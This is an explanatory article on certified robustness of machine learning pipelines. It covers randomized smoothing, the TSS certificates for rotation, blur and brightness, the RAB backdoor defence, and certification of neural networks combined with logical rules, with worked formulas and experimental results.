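# Ce Zhang and Bo Li's work on certified robustness of machine learning pipelines

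## The papers and the method they build on

Research on certified robustness tries to prove, rather than test, that a model's output will remain stable when someone tampers with its input. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network labels a picture and an attacker may alter the picture within a stated limit. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration within that limit changes the label of a particular picture.

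Ce Zhang's group at ETH Zurich and Bo Li's group at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign began publishing on certificates together in 2020, with three preprints in February and March. In *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, Li, Weber and colleagues use a method they call TSS to certify image classifiers against changes such as rotation and blur. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020), first posted on 28 February under a title about "sensing-reasoning" pipelines, extends certificates to neural networks whose outputs feed a set of logical rules. In *RAB* (2020), Weber, Xu and colleagues address backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training data so that the trained model misclassifies inputs containing it.

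The papers took between one and three years to be formally published. TSS appeared at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2021. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) presented the work on logical rules at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and Weber, Xu and colleagues (2023) presented RAB at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In the meantime, the groups also produced *CARE* (2022), a further paper on robust learning with reasoning, and work on fairness, quantum classifiers and shifts in the data.

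RAB has five authors, TSS has eight, and the paper on logical rules has eleven. Zhang and Li are the last two authors on all three, the positions usually given to heads of research groups. It is unclear from the papers which ideas were Zhang's, so any one theorem can't be credited to him in particular. He has since moved into industry, and Together AI lists him as founder and chief technology officer.

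Maurice Weber, a first author of both TSS and RAB, wrote his doctorate under Zhang, and his thesis explains how such papers fit together. *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* (Weber, 2023) treats a machine learning system as a pipeline of data collection, training and deployment, and each stage gives an attacker a different opening. An attacker who can add examples to data gathered from the web can corrupt the model trained on it, which is the threat RAB addresses. An attacker who has access only after deployment can still alter the model's inputs, which is the threat TSS addresses. The paper on logical rules also concerns deployment, but there the model is only one component of a larger system, and the certificate has to cover that system's final answer.

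A guarantee for one stage of the pipeline does not cover another. A certificate against altered inputs shows only that a prediction will not change, so a model trained on poisoned data can make a wrong prediction that is still certified.

### Adversarial examples and the defences against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced such inputs by searching for the small change to an image that most increased the network's error. The change was hardly perceptible, yet the network gave the wrong label. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data, so the flaw was not specific to one training run.

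In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are so linear. A network adds up thousands of weighted pixel values. If an attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to see, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, these changes add up to a large change in the sum. They used this explanation to derive a fast way to make adversarial examples and a defence, adversarial training, which trains the network on such examples with their correct labels.

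Adversarial training has held up fairly well against later attacks, unlike most other defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, Athalye and colleagues then found that seven of nine defences accepted at a major 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences published between 2018 and 2020. An attacker uses the gradient to work out which way to change each pixel. A defence that only scrambles the gradient makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them, so an attacker who finds them another way still succeeds. The successful attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attackers designed them for the particular defence.

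A failed attack does not show that a model is robust, because the attack may have been too weak. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the result as a "cat-and-mouse game" and present formal guarantees as the way out of it. A proof covers every change in the stated set, including those no attacker has thought of.

A certificate covers only attacks within the set, so the cycle ends only for attackers who stay within the defender's stated limit. Even this restricted problem has proved hard. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still count robustness to small, bounded pixel changes as largely unsolved after a decade of work. They also point out that certificates were possible there because the problem included an explicit bound on the attacker, which gave researchers something definite to prove.

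### Randomized smoothing

The most direct way to certify a network is to analyse the network itself and check whether any allowed input is assigned to another class. For common types of network this problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case time needed for an exact answer grows very quickly with the network's size. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), puts the practical limit for exact methods at about 100,000 neurons, and only for networks trained with verification in mind. Approximate methods are faster, but their guarantees are much weaker. Neither kind scaled to ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs.

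Randomized smoothing works with any model because it uses only the model's outputs. It turns the model, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the base classifier on them and returns the label that gets the most votes. The noise is Gaussian, drawn independently for every pixel value from a bell curve whose standard deviation σ sets the strength. Because the vote averages over many nearby images, a small change to the original can change each label's share of the vote only a little. Earlier researchers had proved looser guarantees of this sort, and Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius within which the vote shares guarantee that the label stays the same.

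Their procedure for certifying one image runs as follows.

1. Train the base classifier on noisy images beforehand. A network that has only ever seen clean pictures will often fail on noisy ones, and the vote will be worthless.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of the image and note which class wins. This class, A, is the candidate answer.
3. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A. The fresh draw matters, since the first batch may have picked A partly by luck.
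4. Turn the count into a lower bound pA on the true probability that a noisy copy gets label A, using a confidence level of 99.9%. Take 1 − pA as the upper bound pB on the probability of any other class.
5. If pA is above one half, return A together with a radius R. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. About 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The smoothed classifier will return A for every image within that ℓ2 distance of the original. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

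The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose all the defender knows about the base classifier is that it labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda". When the attacker moves the image a little, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The defender has to consider the classifier that fits the known fact and whose share of "panda" votes falls fastest as the cloud moves. That classifier would label copies "panda" where the old cloud is dense compared with the new one, and something else where the move makes copies more likely.

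Finding that classifier is the same task as finding the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart. Neyman and Pearson solved this in 1933 by sorting the points by the ratio of the two densities and cutting at a threshold. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of the move, so the worst panda region is everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. To contain 90% of the original cloud, the boundary must be 1.28σ away from the image, which is 0.64 when σ = 0.5. If the attacker moves the image by exactly 0.64, the centre of the cloud sits on the boundary and panda gets half the votes, so panda keeps its majority under any shorter move.

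With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the runner-up, whose worst-case region is a half-space on the far side, and its share can grow as the panda share shrinks. At distance r the worst shares are Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) for panda and Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ) for the runner-up. Setting them equal and solving for r gives R. No larger radius can be certified from pA and pB alone, because the flat-boundary classifier is consistent with both and fails just beyond R. A real network may well be more robust than this worst case, but proving it would take more information than vote counts.

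Statistical caution reduces the certified radius. In an example from the TSS talk by Li and colleagues, panda gets 0.80 of the votes, monkey 0.15 and cat 0.05. With σ = 0.5 and those exact probabilities, R would be 0.47, but the shortcut pB = 1 − pA counts monkey and cat as one class and lowers it to 0.42. The number of copies matters more. If 90,000 out of 100,000 copies vote for A, the lower bound on pA is about 0.897 and the radius drops only slightly from 0.64, but if 90 out of 100 do, the radius falls below 0.4. Even if all 100,000 copies vote for A, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

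A radius of 0.64 is small. It covers a change of about 163 of the 255 brightness levels to a single pixel value, or about 5 levels to each of a thousand values. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it comes to less than half a level per value. The random noise that produces the guarantee is far larger. At σ = 0.5, its ℓ2 norm on such an image is typically about 194. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* criticises smoothing in general because its radii are typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice.

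Raising σ increases the certified radius but lowers accuracy, because the base classifier must recognise objects through heavier noise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best model for a radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25. It classified 67% of clean test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certificate at that radius. For a radius of 3.0 they needed σ = 1.0, and the two figures dropped to 44% and 12%. Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction alone from 100 noisy copies.

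The guarantee is probabilistic, because for each image there is a chance of up to 0.1% that the procedure returns a radius that is too large. It also applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, whereas a deployed system counts a finite number and abstains when the result is close. An attacker who stays just inside the radius will rarely get a wrong answer from the system, but can make it abstain much of the time by pushing the vote towards a tie.

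Smoothing probably appealed to the Zurich and Illinois groups because it assumes so little. The theorem holds for any base classifier, and the proof needs only a source of randomness and a count of outcomes. The noise doesn't have to be added to pixels. TSS randomizes the settings of a transformation, such as the amount of blur. RAB adds noise to the training set as well, trains a separate model on each noisy version, and combines their predictions by vote.

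### Three measures of accuracy

Papers in this field report results as three percentages of a test set. Benign accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks that the researchers tried. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and that also has a certificate covering every allowed change.

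Certified accuracy can never exceed empirical robust accuracy when both are measured on the same model, test inputs and set of changes. An image counts towards certified accuracy only if the model labels it correctly and the certificate guarantees that no change in the set alters that label. An attack experiment tries some of those changes, all of which must fail, so the image also counts towards empirical robust accuracy. With smoothing, each certificate has a small probability of being false, so the guarantee is not absolute. Among 500 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5.

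Li and colleagues describe attacks as approaching the true robust accuracy, meaning accuracy against the best possible attacker, from above and certificates as approaching it from below. In the ImageNet result at radius 0.5, 49% of images are certified as safe and 33% are misclassified even without an attack. The remaining 18% are undecided. A successful attack on one of these images shows that it is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't rule that out.

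The ordering is also a check on the mathematics, since an empirical figure well below the certified one would expose an error in the proof or the code. The TSS talk concludes from the expected ordering that the certification is correct. That conclusion is too strong, because a flawed certificate could pass the same check if the attacks were weak.

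## Certifying image classifiers against rotation, blur and brightness changes

A certificate for small pixel changes does not protect against an attacker who brightens the picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and adding 0.4 to each of them changes the image by about 155 in ℓ2 norm. Randomized smoothing typically certifies radii below 1 on such images. A person still sees the same thing in the brighter image, but undefended classifiers often misclassify it. When Li and colleagues let an attacker choose any brightness shift within ±40%, the accuracy of a standard ImageNet model fell from 74.4% to 18.4%.

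Brightness shifts, blurs and rotations are semantic transformations, meaning that they alter many pixels but not what the image shows. They are also simple to describe, since a single number specifies the angle of a rotation or the size of a brightness shift. TSS therefore adds random noise to these numbers, the transformation's parameters, instead of to the pixels.

### Noise on the parameter

To certify against brightness changes, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, shifts the brightness of each by a random amount and returns the most common prediction. Suppose the random shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the attacker has already brightened the image by 0.3. A copy that then gets a random shift of −0.1 ends up 0.2 brighter than the original, the same as a clean image given a random shift of 0.2. The attack therefore only moves the centre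 of the bell curve from 0 to 0.3.

The problem now has one dimension instead of 150,528, and the radius formula from randomized smoothing applies with distance measured in brightness. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certificate covers every shift up to 0.4 × 1.28, or about 0.51, in either direction. Measured across all pixel values, a shift of that size has an ℓ2 norm of almost 200. The large norm doesn't make the certificate stronger overall, because it covers only uniform shifts and doesn't apply if an attacker also alters a single pixel.

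The theorem behind TSS extends this argument to other kinds of noise. It compares two distributions of the parameter: the one the defender draws from, and the one that results once the attacker has acted. As with pixel noise, the worst base classifier gives the right label A only at the parameter values that the attack made rarer by the largest factor, with just enough of them to total pA under the defender's distribution. The probability of those same values after the attack, written ξ(pA), is the smallest share of votes that A can be left with. The same reasoning limits any rival class to 1 − ξ(1 − pB). The prediction therefore cannot change if

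ξ(pA) + ξ(1 − pB) > 1.

To use the theorem, the defender has to know the second distribution. This is possible for resolvable transformations, for which two applications in a row always equal a single application with another parameter. Brightness shifts are resolvable because they add up. So are translations, since moving a picture 3 pixels and then 4 moves it 7. Gaussian blur also adds up if its strength is measured as the squared radius, so strengths of 9 and 16 combine to 25.

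Contrast changes are harder to certify. Li and colleagues model them as multiplying every pixel by a positive factor after the brightness shift. Two brightness and contrast changes in a row still equal one, but the attacker's contrast change rescales the brightness noise that the defender adds afterwards. If the attacker multiplies by 1.4, the defender's noise acts on the original image as if it were 1.4 times narrower. They first calculate how far this could lower the vote for A, and then apply the usual formula to the reduced vote share. With a factor of 1.4, a vote share of 0.90 falls to 0.86 at worst. Blur, brightness, contrast and translation together also form a resolvable transformation, so one certificate can cover an attacker who combines all four.

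Blur needs a different kind of noise, because a bell curve centred on zero would sometimes give negative blur, which doesn't exist. Li and colleagues compared several distributions and chose the exponential, under which heavier blurs are increasingly rare. If the attacker blurs the image by α, the total blur after adding noise is at least α, and every total above α becomes more likely by the same factor. The worst base classifier makes all its mistakes in that upper range. If the noise averages m and pB = 1 − pA, the certificate covers every blur below −m ln(2(1 − pA)).

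For exponential noise with a standard deviation of 10 and pA = 0.99, this formula gives a limit of about 39. A bell curve folded to have only positive values gives 32, and uniform noise gives 17. At pA = 0.9, exponential noise and the folded curve both give about 16, so exponential noise has the advantage only when the vote is nearly unanimous. Certifying heavy blur requires such a vote. For blurs up to 36, the target on ImageNet, exponential noise averaging 10 needs a pA of about 0.986. Noise averaging 5 needs 0.9996, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet was zero. In the experiments, exponential noise also gave the largest average radius on all three image datasets.

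### Rotation and scaling

Rotation is not resolvable, because two turns of 15° give a slightly different image from one turn of 30°. After a rotation, the old pixels no longer line up with the image grid, so the software fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. Turning the image twice averages the pixels twice instead of once. This interpolation error is small, but it invalidates the proof, because random rotations of an attacked image are no longer the same pictures as random rotations of the original. Scaling has the same problem.

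The solution is to use pixel noise again. As the angle changes, the rotated picture traces a curve through the space of all images, and ordinary ℓ2 certificates can cover the whole curve if they are spaced closely enough along it. For rotations within ±30°, Li and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles between −30° and 30°, and rotate the image to each.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the pixels of each rotated image, count the votes and compute an ℓ2 radius. All N images must get the same label. Call the smallest radius R.
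3. Compute an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the nearest of the N sampled pictures.
4. If M is below R, every rotated picture lies within the certified distance of a sample, so the certificate holds for the whole range. Otherwise the image gets no certificate.

M is hard to compute because there are infinitely many angles between two samples. Li and colleagues add more angles within each gap and measure the pixel distance between the image rotated to each of these angles and the images at the two ends of the gap. To cover the remaining angles, they use the image to calculate a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. Pixels far from the centre contribute more to the constant because they move through a longer arc, and pixels in areas of even colour contribute little. Adding the constant times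 the remaining spacing to the measured values gives a bound that holds at every angle.

The extra angles add little computation, because measuring the distance between two pictures doesn't involve the neural network. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the method sampled 556 angles and then 2,000 finer ones in each gap between them. Sampling equally finely on a single level would have meant running the smoothed classifier on about 1.1 million pictures instead of 556.

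The method works only if the sampling is fine. That experiment covered rotations within ±10° combined with brightness changes of up to 10%, and certified accuracy was 70.2%. Accuracy dropped to 42.0% with 200 finer angles per gap instead of 2,000, and to 1.2% with only 56 main angles and 2,000 finer ones. At that last setting, the average M rose to 0.32, but the pixel noise used (σ = 0.05) can certify a radius of only about 0.16, even if the classifier labels every noisy copy correctly.

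### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested TSS on 500 random test images from each of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They set the confidence level of the certificates at 99.9%. They drew 100,000 noisy copies per image for resolvable transformations, and up to 10,000 at each sampled angle or scaling factor for rotation and scaling. They trained the base classifiers on randomly transformed images and penalized inconsistent answers.

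They also attacked both the TSS models and undefended models. The adaptive attacks started from up to 100 random parameter settings. One of these attacks then adjusted each setting step by step to increase the model's error. An image counted as robust only if every attempt failed. The table gives the ImageNet results, with accuracy under the stronger adaptive attack. Without an attack, the undefended model scored 74.4%.

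| Change allowed | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Undefended, under attack | TSS, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% | 72.2% |
| Contrast and brightness ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 72.2% |
| Blur up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% | 59.2% |
| Translation up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% | 73.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
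| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% | 45.8% |

Certification works best for brightness changes. It lowers benign accuracy by about two points, and certified accuracy is within half a point of accuracy under attack, so nearly every image that withstands the attack is also certified. For translation the gap is 19 points, and the images in that gap withstand the attack but have not been proven robust.

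The results for rotation and scaling are much worse. For rotation, benign accuracy falls from 74.4% to 46.2%, and under attack the TSS model is only 0.8 points ahead of the undefended one. For scaling, the undefended model is 13 points better. Li and colleagues give two reasons: a single rotation or scaling is too weak to fool even an undefended model, and certification lowers benign accuracy. The first is hard to reconcile with the rotation result, since the attack halved the undefended model's accuracy. The second seems to explain more, since the rotation certificate relies on heavy pixel noise (σ = 0.5). With σ = 0.25, benign accuracy rose to 55.6%, but certified accuracy dropped to 9.8%.

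Against rotations alone, TSS therefore provides a guarantee on 30.4% of images, but it barely improves measured robustness and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 28 points. Its advantage over the undefended model is larger when the attacker can combine changes. With brightness shifts of up to 20% added to the rotation, the undefended model's measured robustness drops to 21.2%, while the TSS model's stays at 36.8%.

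For rotations within ±10°, TSS certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images, and DeepG, the best of the earlier methods, certified 62.5%. At ±30°, TSS certified 63.6% and DeepG 10.6%. DeepG analyses the network's internal calculations, and its bounds become loose as the range of angles widens. The comparison is inexact because the DeepG figures come from networks that its own developers trained. Li and colleagues had no code for another method, Semantify-NN, so they used its published average to derive a ceiling of 49.37% at ±30°, which is also below TSS's result. None of the earlier methods had certified ImageNet models against arbitrary rotations.

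The certificates are slow to compute. On ImageNet, certifying an image took an average of 45 seconds for brightness changes and 2,358 seconds (39 minutes) for rotation. At that speed, certifying 500 images against rotation would take nearly two weeks on one graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, rotation within ±30° took 141 seconds per image.

Robustness declines gradually outside the certified range. The ImageNet brightness model, built for shifts of ±40%, still had a certified accuracy of 69.6% at ±50%. Li and colleagues also tested their models on 19 types of image corruption, including snow, fog and compression, most of which were not used in training. On the ImageNet version, the TSS model averaged 21.9% accuracy, compared with 18.3% for the undefended model and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method that offers no certificate. These results carry no guarantee, but they suggest that preparing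 for four kinds of change helps somewhat with others.

### What the certificates assume about the image

TSS models idealised versions of these changes. Its brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel, even if the result exceeds the maximum of 1. Saving the result as an ordinary image file clips such values to 1, which destroys detail in the bright areas. The clipped picture is no longer a uniform shift of the original, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Li and colleagues suggest treating the clipping limits as extra parameters of the transformation, but they did not test this.

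Clipping may help explain why the TSS model did worse than the undefended model on heavily brightened ImageNet pictures in the corruption test, scoring 35.8% against 56.8%, even though it had trained on brightness changes. Li and colleagues suspect that the corruption is too severe, and note that some of the pictures are hard even for people. But severity can't be the whole explanation, because the undefended model got more than half of the pictures right. The TSS model was also less accurate to begin with, scoring 61.6% on clean images.

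Translation certificates assume reflection padding, which fills the strip at the edge with a mirror image of the picture. When a real camera moves, new scenery appears there instead. With black padding, two successive translations would not always equal one combined translation, because pixels pushed off the edge are lost. But a defender can still check whole-pixel translations one by one, because there are only finitely many.

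For rotation, TSS blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, so that pixel values don't jump as the corners turn in and out of view. In a square picture this removes about a fifth of the area. The certificate covers rotation by particular software, and a photograph taken with a tilted camera will have somewhat different pixel values. To allow for this, Li and colleagues certified rotation and brightness changes together with any extra change of ℓ2 size up to 0.05. This lowered the certified accuracy on ImageNet only from 26.8% to 26.6%, but the allowance is small, equivalent to changing a single pixel value by about 13 of the 255 brightness levels.

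The defender must also name the transformations in advance, because a model smoothed for brightness has no guarantee against blur. Covering more changes at once weakens the guarantee. For blur, translation, brightness and contrast together, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 32.8%, even though the permitted range of each was much smaller than in the separate tests.

### Later certificates

Later researchers have covered more transformations and moved beyond photographs, in some cases with weaker proofs. In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024) still handle resolvable transformations but replace the formulas worked out for each one with a numerical procedure. The procedure estimates how fast the smoothed classifier's confidence can fall as the transformation's parameters change, and adds this up along a path from the original image to the transformed one. This makes new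 combinations of transformations easier to handle. On ImageNet, they certified 66% of images against gamma correction, a non-linear change of brightness that TSS did not cover.

Where both methods apply, the gains over TSS vary by transformation. Korzh and colleagues report 69% for brightness, against 68% for TSS, and a tie at 59% for blur. For translations of up to 56 pixels along each axis they report 49% against 28%, and for translation combined with brightness 46% against 2%. The translation figure for TSS looks low, since Li and colleagues had certified 50.0% of images for shifts of up to 100 pixels, and moving an image 56 pixels along both axes shifts it by only 79 pixels. Korzh and colleagues used different noise and 1,000 copies per image instead of 100,000, so part of the difference probably comes from the set-up. Their bounds also depend on sampling and approximation, whereas the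 TSS formulas for these transformations are exact inequalities.

Work on driving systems addressed the harder problem of objects that rotate in the physical world. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) adapted transformation-specific smoothing to point clouds, the sets of 3D points recorded by a laser scanner (lidar). *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025), which Bo Li co-wrote without Zhang, then certified systems that combine a camera with lidar to locate the car in front.

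In COMMIT, the car itself rotates or its distance changes in a driving simulator. The method adds separate noise to the image and the point cloud and takes the median of the system's outputs. It certifies that the system detects the car with at least 80% confidence, or that the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the volume they cover together.

Huang and colleagues tested five detectors on 62 simulated scenes with rotations of up to 30°. One camera-lidar system, CLOCs, had certified detection in 50% of scenes and a certified bounding box in 53%. Another, FocalsConv, had certified detection in every scene but a certified box in none. The camera-only detector had certified detection in 76% of scenes and the lidar-only detector in none, and neither had any certified boxes. Combining sensors can help, but how much depends on how the system merges them.

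These guarantees are weaker than those of TSS. The confidence level is 95%, and the proof assumes that within a very small range of angles, the distortion is greatest at the ends of the range. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally but did not prove it. TSS does not need it because there is an explicit formula for rotating a flat picture, from which the Lipschitz constant follows. There is no comparable formula for a simulator that redraws a turning car.

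The term *semantic smoothing* has since also been used for a related defence that varies the viewpoint. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) applies it to synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes, and generates new views of the scene instead of adding random noise. In the paper's experiments, the method was more accurate than randomized smoothing under every attack tried when both used the same number of classifier runs. It was also more accurate on clean images, but generating the views makes each run take more computation. The gains under attack are empirical, so a stronger attack could reduce them.

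## Certifying neural networks combined with logical rules

A TSS certificate protects the answer of a single image classifier. The sensing-reasoning pipeline divides the decision among several neural networks and checks their answers against known facts, for example that every stop sign is an octagon. If an attacker fools only one network, that network's answer conflicts with the others.

Each network in the pipeline is a sensor, which outputs the probability that one yes-or-no statement about the input is true. A Markov logic network combines these probabilities. It consists of logical rules, each with a weight for how strongly it holds, and gives a score to every possible combination of true and false statements. The score is a product. Each true statement contributes its sensor's odds, p/(1 − p), and each satisfied rule contributes e^w, where w is the rule's weight. The pipeline's output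 is the marginal probability of the statement of interest:

probability = Z₁/Z₂.

Z₂ is the total score of all combinations, and Z₁ is the total for those in which the statement is true. Without rules, the calculation returns the sensor's own probability.

Researchers had already built systems of this kind to improve accuracy. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the paper on logical rules, cites several, including one that Zhang co-wrote for extracting gene interactions from scientific papers.

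Zhang's and Li's groups also used rules in KEMLP, an uncertified defence published before the final version of the pipeline paper. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) combined a road-sign classifier with weaker detectors for shapes and symbols. They report that the combination withstood physical attacks, small pixel changes, unforeseen attacks and natural corruptions better than adversarially trained classifiers. They also proved that, under certain conditions, it is more accurate on average than the main classifier alone. The proof assumes that the networks make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when an attacker designs one image to fool them all.

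### What a single rule does

An illustration in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* gives a weight of 10.5 to the rule that a dog is an animal. Since e^10.5 is about 36,000, "dog but not animal" counts for almost nothing. If the dog sensor gives d and the animal sensor gives a, the output for "dog" is then very nearly

da/(da + 1 − d).

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a car so that the dog score rises to 0.8, while the animal score stays at 0.1. The output is 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29, so the attack fails. To succeed, the attacker must also push the animal score above 0.25.

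The same rule can help an attacker who wants to hide a real dog, because the attacker can target the animal sensor as well as the dog sensor. If the dog sensor gives 0.9 and the attacker lowers the animal score to 0.05, the output drops to about 0.31, although the dog sensor is still right. The output can never be higher than d, so the rule protects only against false dog detections.

Protecting a true answer requires a rule that implies it. Gürel and colleagues call such rules permissive, and rules like the one about dogs preventative. Only stop signs are octagonal, so "octagon implies stop sign" is permissive. If an attacker lowers the stop-sign score to 0.4 but the octagon score stays at 0.9, a near-absolute rule raises the output to 0.87. But the rule can also strengthen a false answer. On a picture with no stop sign, where the stop-sign score is 0.1, an attacker who raises the octagon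 score to 0.95 raises the output to 0.69.

### From sensors to a certificate

The certificate has two stages. The first uses randomized smoothing to limit how far a change to the picture can move each sensor's probability. If a smoothed sensor gives p and the change has an ℓ2 size of at most C, the new probability lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and C = 0.25, a dog score of 0.9 can move anywhere between 0.78 and 0.96, and an animal score of 0.95 anywhere between 0.87 and 0.98.

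The second stage finds the lowest output that any scores within these intervals can produce. For the dog rule, the output is lowest when both scores are at their lowest, which gives 0.76. This is above one half, so the answer "dog" is certified. The bound is slightly below the 0.78 that the dog sensor guarantees by itself, because this rule can only lower the output.

The method assumes that an attacker can push every sensor to its worst value at once. Altering a single picture may not produce all of those values together, so the certificate can understate the pipeline's robustness.

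With many rules, the second stage becomes hard because the number of combinations doubles with every statement, reaching about 34 million for twenty-five statements. For arbitrary rules, computing the output is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The paper proves that certification, which only requires determining whether the output can change by more than a given amount, is no easier. It does this by showing how a program that can only determine this could be used to compute the output.

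The proof adds an adjustable bonus β to the logarithm of the score of every combination in which the statement is true. As β rises, the output follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that is steepest where the output is one half. Querying the certification program about larger and smaller changes gives the curve's slope at any β, and a search over β finds the steepest point. There the bonus cancels the original odds against the statement, so its value gives those odds and hence the original output. A fast certification program could therefore be used to count quickly, which makes certification #P-hard.

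This result concerns the worst case, and exact calculation can be feasible when the rules connect the statements sparsely. The paper's method, Algorithm 1, assumes that Z₁ and Z₂ can be computed exactly for any given scores, so the remaining task is to find the worst scores within the intervals. The ratio is difficult to optimise directly because the attacker's choice of scores affects both Z₁ and Z₂.

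Algorithm 1 separates Z₁ and Z₂ by letting the attacker choose the scores for each independently. A real attacker has less freedom, so the bound is valid, but it can be very loose. For the dog picture, it guarantees an output of only 0.015.

Lagrange multipliers tighten the bound. For each sensor, the algorithm adds a multiplier λ times the difference between the log odds of the two chosen scores. This term is zero when the two scores are equal, as they must be in a real attack, so the bound is valid for every λ. Setting λ to −1 for both sensors raises the guarantee for the dog picture from 0.015 to 0.76, the exact minimum.

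The algorithm tries many values of λ, with λ ≥ 0 or λ ≤ −1. In those ranges, the worst scores are always at the ends of the intervals, so each trial takes little computation. A poor search makes the bound looser but still valid. The guarantee depends on exact inference because an error in Z₁ or Z₂ could make the bound false.

### Road signs, stock news and primates

The main experiment in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* used pictures of 12 kinds of German road sign, with 13 extra sensors for attributes such as an octagonal border. Certifying a picture with all 25 sensors took 5.4 seconds. The table shows certified accuracy, first with the best noise level σ for each radius and then with σ fixed at 0.12.

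| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing alone, best σ | With rules, best σ | Smoothing alone, σ = 0.12 | With rules, σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% | 87.1% | 89.0% |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 24.2% |

With the best noise level, the rules add about five points of certified accuracy at the smallest radius and less than one at the largest. The gaps are much bigger at fixed noise because sampling can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ. When σ = 0.12, that limit is 0.46, so the baseline scores zero at a radius of 0.50 however confident the network is. The pipeline doesn't need any single sensor to stay above one half. For example, if the rules say that an octagon or the word "STOP" implies a stop sign, and the scores for all three fall to 0.36, the pipeline still gives the stop sign a probability of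 0.58.

The paper presents this as an advantage for defenders who underestimate the attacker and choose too little noise. But the figures are hard to explain if the sensors have the same sampling limit as the baseline. Beyond that limit, every sensor's interval includes one half, so an attacker could in theory set all 25 scores to one half on any picture. The pipeline would then give the same output for every picture, and at most one of the 12 signs could have a majority. Yet it certifies 73.2% of the pictures. Perhaps the sensors' intervals were narrower than the baseline's, or the attacker could not alter some of the sensors. The comparison at the best noise level is more reliable.

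A second experiment extracted share prices from news articles about nine companies. The sensors used BERT, a language model, to identify the closing price, the percentage change and whether the price had risen. The rules required the prices on consecutive days to agree with the reported change. When an attacker could lower the sensors' confidence by 0.5, the rules raised certified accuracy from 94.7% to 100%. For a reduction of 0.9, they raised it from 38.4% to 58.8%.

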